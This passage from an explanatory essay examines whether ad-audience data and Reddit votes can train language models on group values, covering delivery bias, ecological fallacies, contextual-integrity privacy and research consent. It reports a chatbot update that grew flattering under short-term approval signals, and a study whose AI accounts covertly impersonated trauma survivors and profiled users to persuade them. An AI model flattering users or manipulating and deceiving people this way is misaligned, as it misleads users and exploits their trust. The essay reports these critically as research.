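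An ad's budget also affected who saw it. When Ali, Korolova and colleagues ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience went from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones. Other advertisers compete harder for women, so a low-budget ad loses more of those auctions. In ALPHA's terms, men's index would drop from about 1.1 to about 0.9, and the "more interested" gender would switch from men to women with no change in the ad or in anyone's interests. Bhattacharyya and colleagues hold budgets steady when they pair ads to compare engagement, but they describe no such adjustment for the correlations.

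One of the experiments is evidence against the defense that Meta merely responds to viewers, sending an ad to more women once women start clicking on it. The researchers made pictures with stereotypically male or female content almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while Facebook's software could still read the image. Delivery still differed according to the hidden picture. Viewers couldn't have caused the difference, since the ads looked the same to them.

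Political ads, which are closer to ALPHA's material, show the same pattern. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) tested ads with real campaign content, using identical targeting and budgets. Registered Democrats made up over 65% of the audience for Democratic ads, under 40% for Republican ads and 47% for a neutral ad run at the same time. Reaching the other side also cost more. Among conservative users, 1,000 impressions cost $15.39 for a Bernie Sanders ad and $10.98 for a Donald Trump ad. The skew persisted when users saw a neutral ad that Facebook's software treated as linking to a candidate's page. It did not appear when the researchers targeted people who had donated to campaigns, and they could test only their own ads, so the size of the effect in ordinary campaigns is uncertain.

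Despite these results, ad audiences do carry information about opinion. Facebook's software sent Democratic ads to Democrats because it had inferred their politics fairly well, presumably from years of their activity. But the information is secondhand, because a model trained on the audiences learns Meta's estimate of what each group will respond to, including its stereotypes, mixed with the advertisers' own guesses. If Meta wrongly assumes that older men don't care about childcare, few of them will see childcare ads, and the low numbers will look like a lack of interest.

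Later audits found the same problem in housing and job ads, where more is at stake. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) recounts earlier findings that Meta's system skewed who saw these ads by race and gender, even when the advertiser chose a balanced audience. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta built a system that changes bids to bring an ad's actual audience closer to its eligible one. Imana and colleagues ran the same ads with and without this system. It reduced the skew, but each ad reached fewer people for the same money.

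The correction makes ALPHA's data harder to interpret because it covers only some ads. According to *Into the Unknown* (2026), Meta applies it to housing, employment and credit ads, and to others only if the advertiser asks. For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the legal settlement requires the gender gap to stay within 10% in 91.7% of cases. An even split between men and women on a recent apartment ad may therefore reflect the settlement, and a lopsided audience for a climate ad may reflect Meta's predictions, but ALPHA's index counts both as interest.

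Forum data don't depend on an ad auction, since people on Reddit choose what to upvote. But they can vote only on posts they see, and Gerard and Volkova point out that DGRO learns nothing from silent readers or members who have left. They also warn that a coordinated group could plant votes to change what it learns. Manipulating ad data doesn't require coordination, because anyone with a budget can buy impressions.

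### From groups to people

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), by the sociologist William Robinson, showed that group figures can badly mislead about individuals. In the 1930 US census, states with a larger share of foreign-born residents tended to have a smaller share of illiterate residents (a correlation of −0.53). Across individuals, however, immigrants were slightly more likely than natives to be illiterate (+0.12). The correlations had opposite signs because immigrants had settled in states where the native-born population read well.

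The same thing can happen with ads. Suppose two states have equal populations. In state A, 60% of people engage with an ad about a carbon tax and 60% favor the tax. In state B, both figures are 40%. Within each state, people who engage with the ad are just as likely to favor the tax as people who don't.

| | Engage with the ad | Favor the tax | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 60% | 60% | 36% |
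| State B | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Both states together | 50% | 50% | 26% |

Across the states the correlation is 1. (Any two states with different figures would give 1 or −1, but fifty states with this pattern would also give 1.) Across people it is:

(0.26 − 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ 0.25 = 0.04

The numerator is how far the share of people who do both exceeds what chance would give, and dividing by 0.25 puts the result on the usual scale. Of the people who engaged with the ad, 52% favor the tax, compared with 48% of those who didn't. You would learn almost nothing about a person's opinion of the tax from their engagement with the ad, and nothing at all if you already knew their state.

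The correlation of 1 is still useful to someone who wants to know which state favors the tax more. Bhattacharyya and colleagues are careful to say, when they introduce their analysis, that they are comparing groups rather than linking one person's actions to her beliefs. But their remark about the person who engages with environmental content goes further than that analysis can support. Their data can't be used to check the remark, because Meta publishes only shares of an audience and Pew surveyed different people.

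Gerard and Volkova's results show a milder version of the gap. They sorted pairs of Reddit replies into bins by how strongly voters agreed, then checked whether density identified the more popular reply more accurately in bins with more agreement. On r/asksciencefiction, the correlation across bins was 0.90, but density identified the more popular reply in only 65% of individual pairs.

A model can also seem good at predicting individuals when it only predicts the majority view. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Some of that advantage may come from simply picking the majority's choice. If 70% of people prefer the first life, two people picked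 at random will agree 58% of the time, while a model that always picks the first life will agree with 70% of people and be wrong about everyone in the other 30%.

### What people do and what they endorse

Using real clicks from people shown a random selection of ads, and linking them to each person's own survey answers, would fix these problems. The clicks would then show what each person chose, though that person might still not endorse the choice.

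The economist Amartya Sen spent much of his career on this gap. In one of his examples, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl, although he would have taken one if there had been two. Samuelson's test would count him as inconsistent, but he likes apples and is being polite, and a record of what he ate would show neither. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen argued that people often act out of commitment, doing what they think is right even when they would be better off doing something else. To infer a value from an action, an observer has to know the reason for it. A woman in Texas who stops scrolling at an ad about abortion might agree with it or be furious at it, and the length of her pause wouldn't show which.

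*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, models a user whose impulsive side wants the next video and whose reflective side would rather stop. The company running the platform records only how long she stays. In the model, a change that keeps her longer can leave her either better or worse off, and the company can't tell which from time spent alone, no matter how much of that data it collects.

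This is a practical worry for the eating-disorder communities in DGRO. A member who is trying to recover may be drawn to posts about fasting and reply to them late at night. Her replies help those posts count as accepted. If someone asked her the next morning what an assistant in that forum should encourage, she might well say that it should discourage fasting.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm picked for users with the most recent posts from the accounts those users followed, and asked the users about both. The algorithm's picks contained more anger and more hostility toward political opponents. Users slightly preferred its picks overall, but not its political ones, which are the most relevant to learning what users value. Asking people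 also has a drawback. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, users saw less anger but may also have seen more posts from their own political side.

OpenAI ran into the same difference with ChatGPT in April 2025. A thumbs-up is much better evidence than an ad impression, because the user has read the answer and chosen to approve it. But she does so within moments, before she has acted on the advice, and an answer that takes her side in a quarrel feels good at the time. In its longer account of the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that the changes, including the new signal from thumbs data, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

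OpenAI's standard tests and user trial looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off. The company had no launch test for flattery, and it relied on the good results. The user trial couldn't have shown whether the testers were right, because it measured much the same thing as the thumbs data, which was whether people liked the answers at the time. OpenAI later said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The thumbs data were only one of several changes, but the episode shows that approval data can be misleading in a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that a company can miss this if it tests only for more approval.

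One response is to look for better preferences by asking people after a week or after they have talked it over. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that this doesn't go far enough. They say preferences are a poor stand-in for values, because people form preferences from values that may conflict and don't fit on a single scale. They propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. Doctors, for example, are judged by the standards of their profession rather than by how closely their advice matches what local patients tend to click on. For the man who asks a chatbot whether to lend money to his brother, the equivalent standard might be to explain the risks and ask what he can afford to lose, whatever people in his region would do.

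This objection matters most for setting defaults. It hardly matters for a pollster who wants to predict opinion, and it matters less for a small community whose members have discussed their own assistant and decided that it should sound like them.

### Checks a reviewer can require

A builder can test for most of these failures before training. The last column applies when the project fails the check and can't fix the problem.

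| Check | What the builder has to show | Uses that a failure spoils |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced the differences? | Groups still differ when advertisers and the platform treat them alike | Adapting and setting defaults. Describing survives if surveys confirm the predictions |
| Does the behavior reveal the content of opinions? | It predicts actual survey percentages better than census data do | All three |
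| Does it hold for individuals? | The same people's behavior and opinions go together | Adapting to a single user, and describing one. Group averages survive |
| Who is missing? | Silent and former members would give similar answers | Adapting to the community, setting defaults, and describing the whole community. Describing active members survives |
| Do people endorse it? | They stand by the behavior when someone asks them later | Adapting and setting defaults. Describing what people do survives |

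The builder can use the audits' methods for the first check. Imana and colleagues used only tools open to any advertiser, and the two 2019 experiments cost about $8,500 and $13,700, which is modest for a project that trains a 70-billion-parameter model. The builder could rerun a few dozen ads from the dataset, targeting each at the whole country at two different budgets. If the top-ranked groups change with the budget, the original rankings don't measure interest. Stable rankings would be weaker evidence that they do, because Meta's predictions would still affect who saw the ads at both budgets.

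For the second check, the builder should pick survey questions that weren't in the model's training data and use the model to predict the percentage of each group who will agree. The builder should then compare these predictions with two other sets, one made from census data and past surveys alone and one made by a current model that hasn't been trained on ads. Abdel Haq and colleagues' results suggest that the current model's predictions will be hard to beat. ALPHA's comparisons with Llama 2 don't show whether training on ads would improve a model from 2026.

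The third check requires data that neither Meta's archive nor Pew's surveys contain. A builder would have to recruit perhaps a thousand volunteers to share their activity and answer a questionnaire, then report the correlation between activity and answers across people within each state or age group. Pooling everyone would let differences between groups inflate the correlation, as in the carbon tax example.

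The last two checks require talking to people. For a project like DGRO, the builder could show members some of the reply pairs the software has ranked, ask which reply in each pair they would want an assistant to write, and ask again a week later. The sample should include people who read but never post and, where the moderators can reach them, people who have left. In an eating-disorder community, the builder should plan this with clinicians, as Gerard and Volkova did when collecting their data. The reviewer should agree to the passing score for each check before the builder sees any results.

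## Checking the reuse against the norms under which the data was shared

A project could pass all of those checks and still use people's behavior in a way they would resent. The Utahns who were shown ALPHA's ads on Facebook may accept that Meta uses what they do there to choose their ads, and still object when a software company uses the results to teach a chatbot what people in Utah value. A reviewer can judge such an objection using *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum (2019) sets out in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*.

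### Privacy as appropriate flow

For Nissenbaum, privacy depends on whether information flows in line with the norms of its *context*, not on whether it stays secret. A context is a sphere of social life, such as healthcare, education or friendship, with its own roles, activities and purposes. A patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor loses no privacy, because doctors need to know such things. But a priest who repeats a confession violates the churchgoer's privacy even if he tells only one person.

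To compare a flow with a norm, a reviewer has to specify five parameters:

- the *sender*, who passes the information on (a patient)
- the *recipient*, who gets it (her doctor)
- the *subject*, whom it is about (the patient again)
- the *information type* (her symptoms)
- the *transmission principle*, the condition on which it passes (in confidence)

Other transmission principles include payment, a legal duty, a judge's warrant and the subject's consent, so consent is only one condition among many.

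A description that omits a parameter can make two different flows look the same. If a different shopper glimpses your cart on each of ten days, none of them learns much about you. If one company records the cart on all ten days, the subject and the information type are unchanged, but the recipient is different and can work out more about you. For the same reason, Nissenbaum rejects the argument that anyone may do anything with information that is already public. A court record is public whether it sits in a courthouse drawer or a searchable online database, but it reaches different people under different conditions.

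A flow that breaks an established norm counts as a violation at first sight. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favor of established norms because she takes them to be a settled compromise between many interests. A new practice can overturn the presumption if it does better than the old one on three layers of evaluation:

1. The interests of the people affected, including who gains and who loses.
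2. Ethical and political values, such as fairness, autonomy and political freedom.
3. The purposes of the context.

The third layer is the most distinctive. Patients who fear that employers will see their records may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. Confidentiality therefore serves healthcare as well as the patient. The same reasoning can count against a patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials. When a practice has no real precedent, Nissenbaum lets the reviewer map the flow and then go straight to the three layers.

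### What Meta says the archive is for

Meta's *Ad Library Tools* describes the Ad Library as a database for "ads transparency", where people can find out more about the ads they see. For ads about social issues, elections or politics, Meta adds information on spending, reach and who paid, and it keeps the ads for seven years. The stated aims of Meta's policy for such ads are transparency, accountability and authenticity. All of this concerns advertisers, and the audience percentages fit the same purpose because they let outsiders see whom a campaign reached.

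Researchers have used the archive in that spirit. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) combines the archive's audience figures with Meta's separate targeting data to study how political ads reach men and women. *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025) uses 8,047 American political ads from October 2024 and deliberately calls the audience figures "audience exposure" or "delivery patterns". ALPHA uses the same kinds of figures but treats them as information about what the audience wants.

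It is harder to tell what Meta's terms allow. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say in their preprint that they followed Meta's terms for research use. Meta's Platform Terms cover data that developers retrieve through its programming interfaces. They forbid developers to sell or license the data, or to use it for purposes that Meta's documentation doesn't permit. With a few exceptions, developers may share the data only with recipients who have agreed by contract to follow the same rules. ALPHA's builders offer their annotations under the MIT License, which imposes no such rules. But the Platform Terms exempt some data from these restrictions, so a reviewer should get a written answer on whether the exemption covers the Ad Library.

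Meta's *Research Tools Terms and Conditions* (2025) set stricter rules for the tools Meta opens only to approved researchers, including the dataset of advertisers' targeting choices. They limit those tools to non-commercial research and forbid data mining, commercial exploitation and unauthorized products. They don't list the public Ad Library among the tools, although their general definition of a research tool is broad. A builder can fairly argue that Meta would have listed the Ad Library if it had wanted the same limits to apply. That argument helps in a dispute with Meta, but the people in the ads' audiences had no part in writing either set of terms.

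### Three flows from one user to one model

ALPHA depends on three flows of information, and each has its own norms.

| Parameter | User to platform, for ad delivery | Platform to public archive, for transparency | Archive to model builder, for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user | Meta | Meta, through the archive |
| Recipient | Meta | Anyone | Researchers at Adobe and several universities, then anyone who obtains the dataset |
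| Subject | The user | The advertiser, and the audience as a whole | The same, until the builder derives claims about groups |
| Information type | Activity and interests | Ad text, spending, reach, audience percentages | The same records, which the builder turns into group "preferences" |
| Transmission principle | Free service in exchange for ads | Open disclosure, so that people can scrutinize ads | Meta's terms for the archive, with no notice to the audience |

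Most users would probably expect Meta to use their activity for ads, even if they dislike it. ConductAtlas' *Meta Terms of Service* reproduces the clause telling users that Meta uses their activity and interests to make ads more relevant to them. When Meta publishes the results, anyone can see them, not just one company. But the results include individual users only as part of a percentage and focus mainly on the advertiser.

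Training a model departs further from what users could expect. It again focuses on the audience, this time as groups with tastes and opinions. One of the recipients is a company that sells software to advertisers. Meta keeps a political ad for seven years, but there is no set limit on how long a trained model retains what it learned from one. Under Nissenbaum's theory, the presumption is therefore against the builder, though it is fairly weak because public ad archives are recent and few people have formed any expectation about them.

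### How a defender and a critic fill in the layers

| Layer | Defender | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | The percentages identify nobody, and people whom paid raters represent badly may get a model that suits them better | About half of the training examples teach a model to make ads more persuasive, and the people in the audiences are likely targets |
| Ethical and political values | Millions of people influence the model, instead of a few dozen raters | They influence it without knowing and can't refuse, while advertisers who spend more influence it more |
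| Purposes of the context | Research is a proper use of a public archive, and public opinion is worth understanding | The archive exists so that the public can watch advertisers, and ALPHA makes it a resource for advertisers |

The defender's point about identification is strong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that the archive contains no personally identifiable information, such as names or addresses. This appears to be true of the audiences, but it can't be true of candidates, who run ads under their own names. The claim that more people influence the model is weaker. A user who scrolled past an ad influenced the model only as a passerby influences a traffic count, which is not a form of representation.

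The critic's best argument is that the reuse could undermine the purposes of the context. Nissenbaum similarly argues that researchers who identify people in supposedly anonymous datasets may harm research itself, which depends on trust. If ad archives became raw material for ad-writing software, platforms would have a reason to publish less detailed audience figures, and the researchers who audit political advertising would lose their evidence. Nobody has shown that this would happen, but a reviewer should take the risk seriously because the loss would fall on people who had nothing to do with ALPHA.

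A researcher who trains a model to estimate how opinion differs between states, and publishes the estimates, stays fairly close to the archive's purpose. A company that uses the same data to set a chatbot's defaults needs a much stronger case on all three layers, because its users are neither the people in the audiences nor the public that the archive serves.

A builder can also strengthen the case by leaving the persuasion exercises out of the training. This might barely lower the model's representativeness score. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained a model on one task at a time, training it to write ads for a given group brought its score within 0.25 points of the score from training on the persuasion exercises. The model would still learn to write targeted ads, so this change would answer only part of the critic's complaint about interests.

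A reviewer also can't apply the result to other countries. In the preprint, Bhattacharyya and colleagues plan a dataset of 500 million ads from more than 50 countries. Meta provides additional information about ads shown in the European Union, whatever their subject, and keeps those ads for one year after they last appear. An archive of shoe and furniture ads has less to do with holding politicians accountable, so both sides would have to argue the third layer again.

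DGRO raises a more familiar privacy problem because individual people wrote its records. Suppose a member of an eating-disorder forum describes a relapse to others who have been through the same thing. The page may be public, but she is writing to those members, and the forum's purpose is mutual support. If the builder makes an assistant only for that forum, her words help roughly the people she meant to help, although the builder and its software are new recipients. If the builder sells the model to a diet company, the recipient, the conditions and the purpose all change. Members who heard of the sale might stop describing relapses honestly.

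### From a touch on a screen to a claim about values

Nissenbaum uses the image of a *data food chain* for data that someone derives from other data. Just as larger animals feed on smaller ones, higher-order data depends on the lower-order data beneath it. In ALPHA, the chain might run as follows for an invented ad from a hiking charity:

1. A phone registers a finger resting on the screen.
2. Meta records that a woman in Utah watched a video about trails.
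3. Meta predicts that she will respond to the charity's ad and shows it to her.
4. The archive reports Utah's share of the ad's audience.
5. The builder corrects for population and ranks Utah first.
6. The model learns that this kind of message appeals to Utahns.

According to Nissenbaum, companies commonly assume that if they hold data legitimately, they may use whatever they infer from it. Her best-known counterexample is the American retailer Target, which analyzed purchases to work out which customers were pregnant. Customers who accepted that the store knew what they had bought could still be shocked that it knew about a pregnancy. She argues that being able to infer something doesn't show that inferring it is acceptable. A reviewer has to judge the inferred information by its own five parameters, whatever norms governed the purchase data.

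The danger of a derived product sometimes justifies restricting its ingredients. Ammonium nitrate is an ordinary fertilizer, but people have made bombs from it, so the US government proposed requiring anyone who buys more than a set amount to register. Meta could similarly publish coarser audience figures for its ad data, or ask large-scale users of the archive what they intend to build.

Nissenbaum acknowledges that machine learning causes trouble for her theory. Her norms apply to information that means something to people, such as a diagnosis or a salary. Much of what devices record, such as a finger touching a screen, has no such meaning. She calls these records *data primitives*. Someone with temperature, light and motion readings from a large building can work out who is in which room, yet the maker of a system for controlling lights and heating insisted that privacy was irrelevant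 to its product because the sensors measured only those things. Developers often can't predict what later analysis will reveal, so they can't know in advance which norms apply.

Software can also sort people by their likely responses without using any category a person could name. ALPHA does something similar when it shifts a model's default answers. The finished model contains no explicit statement that Utahns value the outdoors, so a reviewer has nothing to enter under "information type".

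Nissenbaum once hoped that analysts could protect privacy by examining information flows case by case, but she now thinks there is too much data for that approach. She offers principles rather than a full solution. She says companies should let others inspect how they derive information from data, answer for the results, and have to show that the results do no harm and meet people's expectations. For a project like ALPHA, the builder could ask the model the same hundred questions before and after training, on behalf of a dozen groups, and publish every answer that changed. People in those groups could then see what assumptions about them training had added to the model's answers.

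She is also drawn to adding a sixth parameter, *use*, as her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged. American privacy rules for health and financial data often depend on what the recipient does with the information. She is particularly worried about company takeovers. If the rules forbid one firm from sending its records to another, the second firm can still get them by buying the first.

ALPHA is a good argument for the sixth parameter. Suppose two teams at the same university download the same file from the Ad Library under the same terms. One checks whether Meta shows job ads mainly to men, and the other trains a model to write more persuasive ads. At download, both cases have the same sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle, and they differ only in how the data is used. Data protection law has a related idea, purpose limitation.

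### Percentages that are about nobody in particular

Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of *personal* information, and Utah's share of an ad's audience isn't information about any particular person. A strict reader could conclude that the theory stops applying once Meta adds up the figures. That would exempt ALPHA from the whole analysis and make the absence of names a complete defense.

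Her discussion of marketing profiles suggests a partial answer. Data brokers invented the label "Rural everlasting" for older, less educated people with little wealth who live in the countryside. The label describes a type of person, but companies use it to decide which individuals see an offer or pay a higher price. She also points out that analysts can use patterns in one dataset to learn about people who were never in it.

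The theory therefore covers both ends of ALPHA's chain. At the start, Meta collects information about a particular woman's activity. At the other end, a chatbot that identifies its user as a woman from Utah may adjust its advice to what it has learned about Utahns, which means making an assumption about her. She is the subject of that assumption whether or not she was ever in the data, and the information type is her presumed outlook, which she hasn't supplied.

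The percentage in between falls outside the five parameters, although the third layer can still apply to it. Nissenbaum argues that the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data, damaged democratic government as well as those users. But if a county health office uses a model only to guess how many residents over 65 want an evening clinic, no individual is the subject at any later point, and the residents have little ground for complaint under contextual integrity. An objection to that use would have to rest on harm to the group.

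### Asking people what they expected

Applying the theory requires knowing the norms, and a builder shouldn't guess them. Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum studied people's expectations in two large survey experiments, published in 2016 and 2017. Participants judged short scenarios that varied details such as the recipient or the type of information, so the researchers could measure how much each detail mattered. Nissenbaum reports that people paid attention to all five parameters, and that they could interpret the same scenario differently from one another when it left some of them out.

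The law professor Mihailis Diamantis quotes further results in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025). People considered commercial use of information inappropriate even when the subject had willingly disclosed it. In the experiment on public records, participants under 35 were more critical of getting information from data brokers or online government records than of asking the person directly. This counts against the idea that publishing information makes every later use acceptable. But both experiments predate today's chatbots, and a record about one person may bother people more than a state's share of an audience.

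A builder could run a version for ad archives cheaply. The scenarios might vary who receives the data (a journalist, a university or an advertising software company), what they do with it (audit ads, estimate opinion, write ads or set a chatbot's defaults) and whether it consists of individual records or state percentages. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 scenarios, and each participant could judge a random handful. If people objected to the percentages almost as much as to the individual records, the builder could not assume that removing names solved the problem. The result wouldn't decide the matter alone, since Martin and Nissenbaum treat popular opinion as only one of the things that make an expectation legitimate.

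### Where the theory fails or people misuse it

Builders may claim to have applied contextual integrity when they have tested something else. *Position: Contextual Integrity Is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) examines nine papers that use the theory to evaluate chatbots or AI agents. Eight replaced the theory's idea of appropriate information flow with another standard, such as preventing leaks of sensitive data, sharing as little as possible or complying with a statute. Many also treated a "context" as a single task, like booking a trip, rather than a sphere of life with its own purposes. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu consider this work useful but warn that it can lead to wrong conclusions about privacy.

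They especially criticize using laws as a substitute for norms. Taking a stranger's photo on a train may be legal and still violate her privacy. Similarly, a builder who has complied with Meta's terms must still show that the reuse fits the norms under which the data was shared. A good score on one of these benchmarks doesn't show this, because the benchmarks test what a model reveals or passes on when someone uses it, not whether the builder obtained its training data appropriately.

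Diamantis has a more basic objection. He predicts that even a neutral judge who sincerely tried to apply the theory would usually side with companies over users. The judge would have to weigh freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and other values with no ranking among them, and decide which context applies. Supporters of the theory compare Google's search engine to a public library, where a reader's history is confidential. But Diamantis had to show his driver's license to get his son a library card, so Google could use the same comparison to justify demanding identification before every search.

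ALPHA is just as open to competing descriptions. Its builders could call the context scientific research, a user could call it keeping up with friends, and an election monitor political accountability. Each description starts the analysis from a different norm. Diamantis expects the side with more money and expertise to win such arguments. A company that loses can also change its practice slightly and try again, and if a court wrongly allows a practice, it gradually becomes normal.

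This is Diamantis's prediction about courts, not a finding from decided cases, and he doesn't claim any rival theory would do better. But a company's internal review may be even more lopsided than the courtroom he describes. The builder describes the project, employs the people who understand it and can resubmit after a refusal, while audience members don't know the review is happening.

Norms can also drift toward whatever companies already do. AI developers have trained on Reddit votes for years, and if enough of them train on ad audiences too, people may come to expect it without having agreed to it. Nissenbaum's presumption in favor of established norms would then favor the builder. She concedes that critics may call this presumption naive, because powerful people often establish the norms. She replies that reviewers can use her three layers to identify unjust established practices as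 well as harmful new ones. That reply is sound only if reviewers apply the layers even after finding that a practice is common.

Diamantis suggests three repairs: favoring one party's view of the context, ranking the values, and prohibiting some practices outright. He doubts that the result would still be contextual integrity, but that doesn't matter for a reviewer's purposes. Someone independent of the builder should write the first description of the context, from the point of view of the people whose behavior was recorded. The reviewer should apply the norms that held when those people used the platform, which for most of ALPHA's ads means 2023 or earlier, and should rank the values before seeing the builder's case. Some uses, such as writing political ads for the same groups whose behavior trained the model, can go on a list of permanent prohibitions.

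## Deciding what consent the reuse needs

When a reuse differs from what people expected, the builder can ask them for permission. But asking is slow, some people will refuse, and the builder of a dataset like ALPHA can't know who saw the ads.

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did, because stored blood and records that patients provided for one purpose are useful for other studies that nobody had planned at the time. Researchers call such reuse *secondary use*.

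### Three principles from medical research

American research ethics rests largely on the *Belmont Report*, which a national commission published in 1979. It pairs each of its three principles with a practice: *respect for persons* with informed consent, *beneficence* with weighing risks against benefits, and *justice* with choosing research subjects fairly.

For a project like DGRO, respect for persons means finding out whether members of an eating-disorder forum agree to the use of their posts. Beneficence means judging whether the resulting assistant would help them more than it harmed them. Justice means checking why the builder chose this forum. The choice is unfair if the builder made it because the members are less able to object than a bank's customers would be.

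Beneficence and respect for persons can conflict. Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, part of a textbook on digital social research, gives the example of a health researcher who secretly watches people shower to learn how a disease spreads. If nobody finds out, someone who thinks only of beneficence might see no harm, but someone who starts from respect for persons would say that the spying itself wrongs the people being watched. Likewise, a builder who argues that nobody in an ad's audience was harmed has addressed beneficence but not respect for persons.

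### Who counts as a human subject

The US government turned the Belmont principles into regulations known as the Common Rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the government first issued the rule in 1991 and substantially revised it in 2017. Researchers covered by it generally need informed consent and approval from an *institutional review board*, a committee that checks research for risks to the people studied.

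The rule protects only *human subjects*. Its text, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher does one of two things:

- obtains information by interacting with the person or intervening in their life
- obtains, uses, analyzes or generates *identifiable private information*

Information about a person's behavior is private if they could reasonably expect that nobody was watching or recording. Information they gave for a specific purpose is also private if they could reasonably expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows, or could readily work out, whose it is.

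By this definition, the people who saw ALPHA's ads are not human subjects, because the researchers have only percentages. DGRO is less clear, because a post on an open Reddit page is hardly private, but a post in a forum where moderators approve each new member might be.

Secondary research using identifiable private information is exempt if the information is publicly available. A separate exemption covers researchers who record the information in a form that doesn't readily reveal identities and who don't contact or try to re-identify anyone. A builder who copies public posts could therefore keep the usernames and still qualify for the first exemption.

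The 2016 OkCupid data release shows that the public availability of data does little to settle what consent its reuse needs. Two Danish researchers, Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Bjerrekær, copied the profiles of nearly 70,000 users of the dating site and posted them online for anyone to download. The data included usernames, sexual orientation, religion and answers to thousands of personal questions. They defended the release by saying that all the data was already public. But OkCupid let users hide their profiles from people who weren't logged in, so some had probably tried to limit who could see their answers. The host took the data down after OkCupid made a copyright complaint, but people had already downloaded it.

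Many researchers still defend their use of people's posts by pointing out that the posts are public. Orrù, in *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data 'up for grabs'?*, cites a review of 132 articles that analyzed posts from social media and blogs. Two thirds of them reported no ethical issues, and those that justified using the posts mostly gave this reason.

Removing names also protects people less than it used to. The Congressional Research Service notes concerns that AI is making it easier to re-identify supposedly anonymous records. Someone who finds a distinctive sentence in a training set may need only a search engine to find its author. A builder can test for this in an afternoon by searching for sentences from a sample of records, without waiting for federal agencies to reexamine what counts as identifiable, which the Common Rule requires at least every four years.

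### Research that no board has to review

Most company research falls outside the Common Rule, which covers only research that the federal government conducts, supports or regulates. The rule also defines research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so a company that studies its users only to improve its own chatbot may not be doing research under that definition. Universities can apply the rule's standards to all their researchers, whoever pays for the work, so a joint project may need review at one institution and not at another.

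Facebook's study of emotional contagion, published in 2014, fell into this gap. For a week in January 2012, the company reduced the number of happy or sad posts that 689,003 users saw, to find out whether their own posts would change, and found a tiny effect. Cornell University's review board decided it didn't need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes and the Cornell researchers worked only with the results. The paper argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they joined. But Facebook didn't add research to the uses listed in that policy until May 2012, four months after the experiment. The journal later published a statement of concern that the company's practices might not have met the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. It also acknowledged that Facebook, as a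 private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule.

ALPHA also involves both company and university researchers, although they did not change what anyone saw. A reviewer should therefore ask which institution reviewed the data collection, which reviewed the training, and whether each assumed the other had done the review.

Board approval can also cover less than it appears to. Under the eCFR text, boards are to weigh the risks to research subjects but not the possible long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn. If a chatbot trained on a forum's posts later gives strangers harmful advice, that is largely outside the board's job. A board approved the broader study of online communities that Gerard and Volkova's eating-disorder data came from. That approval is good evidence that someone checked how the researchers handled the posts, but it doesn't show that anyone approved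 putting an assistant into the forums.

The Congressional Research Service asks whether the rule protects people well enough when researchers reuse identifiable information to develop AI. Until the government changes the rule, a builder who wants comparable protection will have to adopt it voluntarily.

### When a board can waive consent

A builder who uses identifiable private records, such as messages from a closed support group, can ask a board to waive consent. Under the Common Rule, the board must find that:

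1. The research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning the harm or discomfort people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations.
2. The researchers could not practicably do the research without the waiver.
3. They could not practicably use records that don't identify anyone.
4. The waiver will not harm people's rights or welfare.
5. Where appropriate, the researchers will give people more information afterwards.

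Builders will probably rely most on the second condition, since nobody can contact everyone who wrote nine million posts. But they may not need that many. In Gerard and Volkova's tests on seven Reddit communities, their density ranking reached 95% of its best accuracy with between 50 and 1,450 training pairs, depending on the community. Those were question-and-answer communities, and training a model takes more data than ranking replies. Even so, before claiming that consent is impracticable, a builder should have to show that a few thousand posts from members who agreed would not be enough.

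In 2025 an experiment by University of Zurich researchers showed what can go wrong with the other conditions. The researchers ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Over about four months, the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without revealing that AI wrote them, and some accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counselor. For some comments, a second model read a user's posting history and guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the AI could exploit these traits in its argument. The instructions to the second model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

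The researchers argued that the experiment would not have worked if people had known about it. This addresses the second condition but not the fourth, because the community's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. After the moderators told members about the experiment in April, the researchers agreed not to publish.

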